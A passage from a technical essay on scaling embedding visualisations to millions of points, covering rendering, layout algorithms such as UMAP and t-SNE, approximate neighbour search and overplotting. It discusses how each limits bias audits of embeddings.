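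*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that geometry can still be useful for prediction if researchers commit to one quantity, so that the prediction can be proved wrong. For a résumé search, an auditor could take pairs of résumés that are identical except for a male or female name, use their vectors to predict how many places lower the one with the female name will rank for each job advertisement, and record the predictions. Comparing them with the finished system's rankings would show how much of the bias in the vectors reaches its users.

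## Performance with thousands to millions of points

An embedding collection may hold millions of items. To inspect one that large, a computer has to draw the points, compute their positions on the page and find each item's neighbours in the full space, and a person has to make sense of the result. Software has become far better at the three computing tasks since 2020, but it has done much less to help people interpret the result.

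### Why whatlies stopped at a few thousand points

In 2020, Warmerdam and colleagues wrote that whatlies couldn't offer interactive plots with "many thousands of data points", a limitation they attributed to Altair, the Python library that produces the plots. An Altair chart is a text description of a plot that includes the data, and the web browser does the drawing. According to the *Large Datasets* page of Altair's documentation, a large chart therefore enlarges the notebook file, slows down the web page and leaves the calculations to JavaScript, which handles large amounts of data slowly. By default, Altair raises an error if the data has more than 5,000 rows. Users can turn off this check, which exists mainly to make them think about how to handle the data.

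A scatterplot needs one row of data per item, so a 5,000-row limit allows up to 5,000 words. A distance map drawn the same way needs one row per cell, so the same limit allows at most 70 items.

Altair now works with VegaFusion, an add-on that counts, averages and filters the data before the browser receives them. Altair's limit rises to 100,000 rows and applies only to the rows left after those calculations. For a histogram of a million items, the browser needs only the heights of the bars. Kruchten, Mease and Moritz (2022), in *VegaFusion*, found that three linked histograms of a million rows appeared in 0.6 seconds instead of 9.5. A scatterplot gains little, because every item still needs its own dot. For several million points, Kruchten and colleagues recommend a density heatmap, which colours each small area by the number of points in it. Altair can also send the browser a finished image,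 but the user then can't zoom, select or search.

### Drawing on the graphics processor

Ren and colleagues excluded plots made with general plotting libraries from their comparison of embedding tools because such plots slow down at a few thousand points. Their own program, Embedding Atlas, uses WebGPU to give a web page direct access to the computer's graphics processor, which draws many points at once. One small program on the processor turns each record into a square, and another trims the square to a circle and blends overlapping colours so that the drawing order doesn't matter.

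On a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip and a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, Embedding Atlas drew up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second, and more than 10 million at about 25. Its density mode, which adds shading and contour lines, was about as fast at that size. On a larger screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), the rate for 5 million points fell from 46 to 33 frames per second.

The test used artificial data with already known positions and involved no users, so it measured only drawing performance. A smooth display may still help people explore more. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that analysts make fewer observations when a program responds slowly.

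### Distance maps outgrow the screen

A distance map grows with the square of the number of items, and a faster chip doesn't help it fit on the screen. At one pixel per cell, a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels (2.56 million in total) has room for 1,600 items. Fitting in 50,000 items would put about 977 cells on each pixel. Memory is a looser limit. Fifty thousand items form about 1.25 billion distinct pairs (50,000 × 49,999 / 2), and their distances take up about 5 GB at four bytes each, which many laptops can hold.

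The simplest solution is to draw a random sample of 1,600 items, or 3.2% of the collection. Large clusters still appear as blocks, but small ones disappear. For a group of 20 items, the chance that the sample contains at most one of them is 87%, and a single item can't form a block. Sampling also breaks up neighbourhoods, because an item's nearest neighbour has only a 3.2% chance of being in the sample.

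Another approach is to reorder the rows so that similar items are next to each other, using the tree from a hierarchical clustering. This keeps every distance, but because the order has only one dimension, an item that belongs to two groups can sit in only one block. Its closeness to the other group shows up as a thin stripe away from the diagonal. The order is also partly arbitrary, because the two sides of every fork in the tree can be swapped. A tree of n items therefore allows 2^(n−1) orders, and adjacent items on either side of a block's edge may be very different. Even random data will show some close pairs along the diagonal after sorting. As with a t-SNE plot, shuffling each coordinate across the items, then clustering and sorting again, gives a map for comparison.

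A program can also summarise the distances, for example by colouring each pixel by the average of its 977 cells. If one of those cells has a distance of 0.1 and the rest have 0.8, the average is 0.7993, and the close pair is no longer visible. Showing the smallest distance instead would keep the pair visible, but would make all 977 pairs look close. Averages suit questions about groups, such as whether a list of job titles lies closer to female words than to male ones, because the answer depends on many pairs. A small map with one cell per pair of lists can show these averages.

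### Labels for a crowded plot

When a plot has millions of dots, clicking on them one by one to find out what a region contains is impractical. A contour plot gives an overview, but in a user study by Robertson and colleagues, contours alone made it harder to explore small neighbourhoods. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) therefore combines contours and dots with text labels that change as the user zooms, like place names on an online map.

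WizMap starts from a finished projection plot, usually made with UMAP. It divides the plane into four equal squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. For every smallest square, it joins all the texts into one long document and finds words that are frequent there but rare in other squares. It then merges the squares four at a time and repeats the calculation, which takes little compute because the word counts from the four squares can be added together. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. For images, the program shows the ones closest to the middle of the group instead of keywords.

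Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the size of the squares, and they left a user study to others. The few keywords in a label also describe only what is typical of a square. If 20 of a square's 5,000 texts contain a slur, the slur is unlikely to appear in the label.

One example shows how a large plot can lead users to too strong a conclusion. It overlays 1.8 million prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 1.8 million of the resulting pictures, all embedded with CLIP. A region of prompts about films contains relatively few pictures, while the pictures include a dense cluster of painted portraits. The hypothetical user in the example suspects that Stable Diffusion has trouble with photorealistic faces. That may be true, but the difference could also come from the embedding model, because CLIP tends to separate images from texts anyway.

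Embedding Atlas finds the regions to label by clustering the plot. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*, describe the method:

- The program turns the dots into a smooth density map, typically 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
- From each pixel it climbs to the densest neighbouring pixel until it reaches a peak. Pixels that lead to the same peak form a cluster.
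- If a peak lies very close to the border of its cluster, the program merges the cluster with the one across the border.
- It cuts away areas where the density is below a tenth of the cluster's peak.

For 1.28 million images, the density map took 35 milliseconds and the clustering took 55 milliseconds. Supercluster, a fast library for clustering points on geographical maps, took 5.6 seconds. After the first step, the running time depends on the number of pixels and clusters, so extra points add almost no time. Writing the labels takes much longer, about 36 seconds for 250 clusters in a collection of 200,000 chatbot conversations.

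This method clusters points by their positions in the flat plot, not in the embedding space. Its inventors argue that clusters from the embedding space can overlap on the page, where their labels would confuse readers. They concede that the result doesn't faithfully represent clusters in the original data. Errors in the layout can therefore become labelled clusters. Van der Hoorn and colleagues observed UMAP cutting a bundle of nerve fibres in two, and this method would probably have found two clusters there. With text, each half would also get its own plausible keywords, which would make the false split more convincing. To check a border between two labels, a user can take the items on one side and count how many of their neighbours in the embedding space lie on the other.

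### Computing the layout

t-SNE or UMAP has to position the points before they can be plotted. The original t-SNE calculates a force between every pair of points at every step, which means about 500 billion pairs for a million points. Pezzotti, Lelieveldt and colleagues (2015), in *Approximated and User Steerable tSNE for Progressive Visual Analytics*, explain the two shortcuts in Barnes–Hut t-SNE, the first widely used fast version. It keeps affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity. It also stores the points in a tree of nested squares and treats a distant group as a single point. The work then grows with n log n instead of n². Later programs are faster still because they calculate the repulsive forces on a grid.

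Landmark methods save time by comparing items with a small subset of the collection. Li (2026), in *FastUMAP*, picks at most 5,000 items as landmarks, links every item to its nearest landmarks and then places all items with forces like UMAP's. Li tested it on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, first reduced to 50 dimensions with PCA. The last column shows how often an item's five nearest neighbours on the page correctly predict its digit:

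| Method | Time | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| FastUMAP | 4.7 s | 90.3% |
| UMAP | 19.4 s | 97.4% |
| openTSNE | 49.5 s | 97.7% |
| Barnes–Hut t-SNE | 75.1 s | 97.8% |

The times are not fully comparable, because Barnes–Hut t-SNE ran on one processor core and the others on several. FastUMAP was four times as fast as UMAP but made almost four times as many errors. Li recommends it for repeated exploratory runs, such as comparing settings. In larger collections, the errors are likely to affect small groups most. If a program draws 5,000 landmarks at random from a million items, a group of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the program must attach all 100 items to landmarks from other groups.

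Other recent work keeps the full neighbour graph and speeds up the placement. UMAP applies each of its random repulsions immediately, so their order affects the plot. *ibUMAP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a grid to calculate the repulsion from all points, then moves them all together. On ordinary processors, it was typically 3.3 times as fast as the standard UMAP program, or 5.8 times as fast with a fixed random seed. Its plots also varied less between runs. In a controlled comparison on 59 data sets, the average share of neighbours preserved fell by about two percentage points.

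Graphics processors bring the largest gains. NVIDIA, which makes them, reports that a new way of finding neighbours cut the time for 20 million vectors of 384 numbers from 10 hours to 2 minutes on its H100 chip. Collections too large for the chip's memory can be processed in batches. *Massive-Scale Out-of-Core UMAP on the GPU* (2026) projects a 74-fold speedup over an ordinary processor for this approach, rather than measuring it, because the ordinary processor couldn't finish the largest collections.

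Users can also look at a plot before it is finished. GPUMAP, a program introduced in November 2026 (Jung and Jo, *GPUMAP*), showed a first plot of data from a collection of 5 million records after 8.4 seconds. Standard UMAP on a graphics processor showed nothing until it finished after 50.4 seconds. The early plot contains only the records processed so far, so a group missing from it may still appear later.

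Computing a layout faster doesn't make it more faithful. Preserving every neighbourhood generally takes more dimensions as the collection grows, but a plot still has only two. Default settings also have a different effect on larger collections. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours is 1.5% of 1,000 points but 0.0015% of a million, so the plot reflects ever smaller neighbourhoods unless the user raises the number.

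### Finding the neighbours

Most of the speed in these programs comes from approximate neighbour search. An exact neighbour graph for 3 million items requires 4.5 trillion comparisons. The usual shortcut on graphics processors is nearest-neighbour descent, which works because a neighbour's neighbour is often a neighbour too. It starts by giving each item a random list of neighbours. For each item, it then takes the items on its list and the items whose lists include it, compares them all with one another, and updates their lists with any closer neighbours it finds. After several rounds, hardly any lists change and the program stops.

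Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that such a search finds. Jung and Jo measured it for GPUMAP on a desktop computer with a professional graphics card. The times below cover the whole plot:

| Collection | Items | Numbers per item | Time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover records | 581,012 | 54 | 27 s | 100% |
| Mouse brain cells | 1,306,127 | 50 | 69 s | 95% |
| LAION images | 2,000,896 | 512 | 141 s | 92% |
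| MARC texts | 1,200,000 | 768 | 96 s | 84% |
| Google News words | 3,000,000 | 300 | 198 s | 80% |

The two text collections did worst. The dataset in the last row has the same size and vector length as the word2vec embedding in which Bolukbasi and colleagues studied gender bias. At 80% recall, a list of 15 neighbours lacks three of the true ones on average.

Missing neighbours affect a plot less than a neighbour list. Jung and Jo compared the plots with those from repeated runs of standard UMAP, on a scale where 1 means as close a match as another standard run. The Google News plot scored 0.96, though the MARC plot scored only 0.74. Pezzotti and colleagues also found that moderate approximation left a t-SNE plot of handwritten digits nearly unchanged. But if "midwife" is missing from the list for "nurse", a reader can't tell from the list. The search probably misses some items more often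 than others. It finds candidates through other items' lists, so an item that appears on hardly any list should be the hardest to find.

A single neighbour list can be computed exactly. Comparing "nurse" with all 3 million Google News vectors takes 900 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second if the 3.6 GB of vectors fit in its memory. Only the complete graph, which has a list for every item, takes a long time to compute. Someone investigating a few hundred words for bias can therefore use exact lists even in a collection this large.

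Approximate search is hard to avoid with hundreds of millions of items. The vectors for LAION-400M, at 512 numbers per image, would fill about 850 GB. It is then worth computing exact neighbour lists for a sample of queries and comparing them with the approximate ones. The sample should include the groups under investigation, since recall can be high on average but poor for rare items.

### Reading millions of dots

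When there are more dots than the screen has room for, they cover one another, a problem known as overplotting. If 5 million dots, each 3 by 3 pixels, are spread evenly over half of a 1,600 by 1,600 pixel view, about 35 dots cover each pixel in that half. If the dots are opaque, the reader sees only the one drawn last. If they are transparent, one red dot among 34 grey ones changes the colour by about 3%, too little to notice. The overlap is worse in real plots, because most points crowd into a small part of the area.

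Density maps avoid clutter by showing how many points lie in each place, but a group of 50 unusual items inside a clump of 100,000 makes no visible difference. Fekete and colleagues suggest shading dense areas and drawing individual dots in sparse ones, so that outliers stay visible. This helps with items at the edge of a plot but not with a small group in the middle of a larger group. They also point out that only 2% of articles at the main visualization conference use a keyword related to scalability.

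Ren, Hohman and Moritz consider overplotting negligible in interactive tools because users can zoom, pan and filter. Zooming separates the dots, but the user has to know where to zoom. At one dot per 100 pixels, 5 million dots fill about 195 screens, and reading them all at one per second would take 58 days without a break. Filtering is more useful if the records have a suitable column, such as country or date.

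Computing a new layout for just a dense region can also help. *MIA* (Rave, Kronenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can do this for chemical images, where a data set may have millions of pixels. But someone must first suspect that the region is worth a closer look.

A rare problematic association is therefore easier to find by searching than by browsing. Suppose that 50 captions in a collection of a million link a particular ethnic group to crime. Someone who reads 1,000 captions at random has a 95% chance of seeing none of them, and would have to read about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A search for the group's name and a word such as "thief" compares the query with every caption and could put several of the 50 on the first page. Birhane and colleagues found that searches for ordinary words like "Aunty" returned pornography.

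A plot may also scatter the relevant items. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMAP plots of CLIP vectors can group pictures by artistic style instead of subject. Photographs, cartoons and paintings of nurses would then lie in three places, and a user who looked at only one could miss a pattern common to all three. A text query for "nurse" can bring them together, although the results still depend on which pictures are close to the query in CLIP's embedding space.

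Queries are limited because people have to think of them. Fekete and colleagues describe a circular problem in which users can't write good queries until they know what the data contain, and can't find that out without querying. Browsing can help, since the labels on a plot may suggest terms that an auditor would not have thought of. A program can also run queries in bulk. Looking up 50 neighbours for each of 200 social group names produces at most 10,000 items, which several people could read in a day or two. For a known contrast such as gender, the program can score all 3 million words on the gender direction with about as much computation as a single query, and list the highest- and lowest-scoring words.
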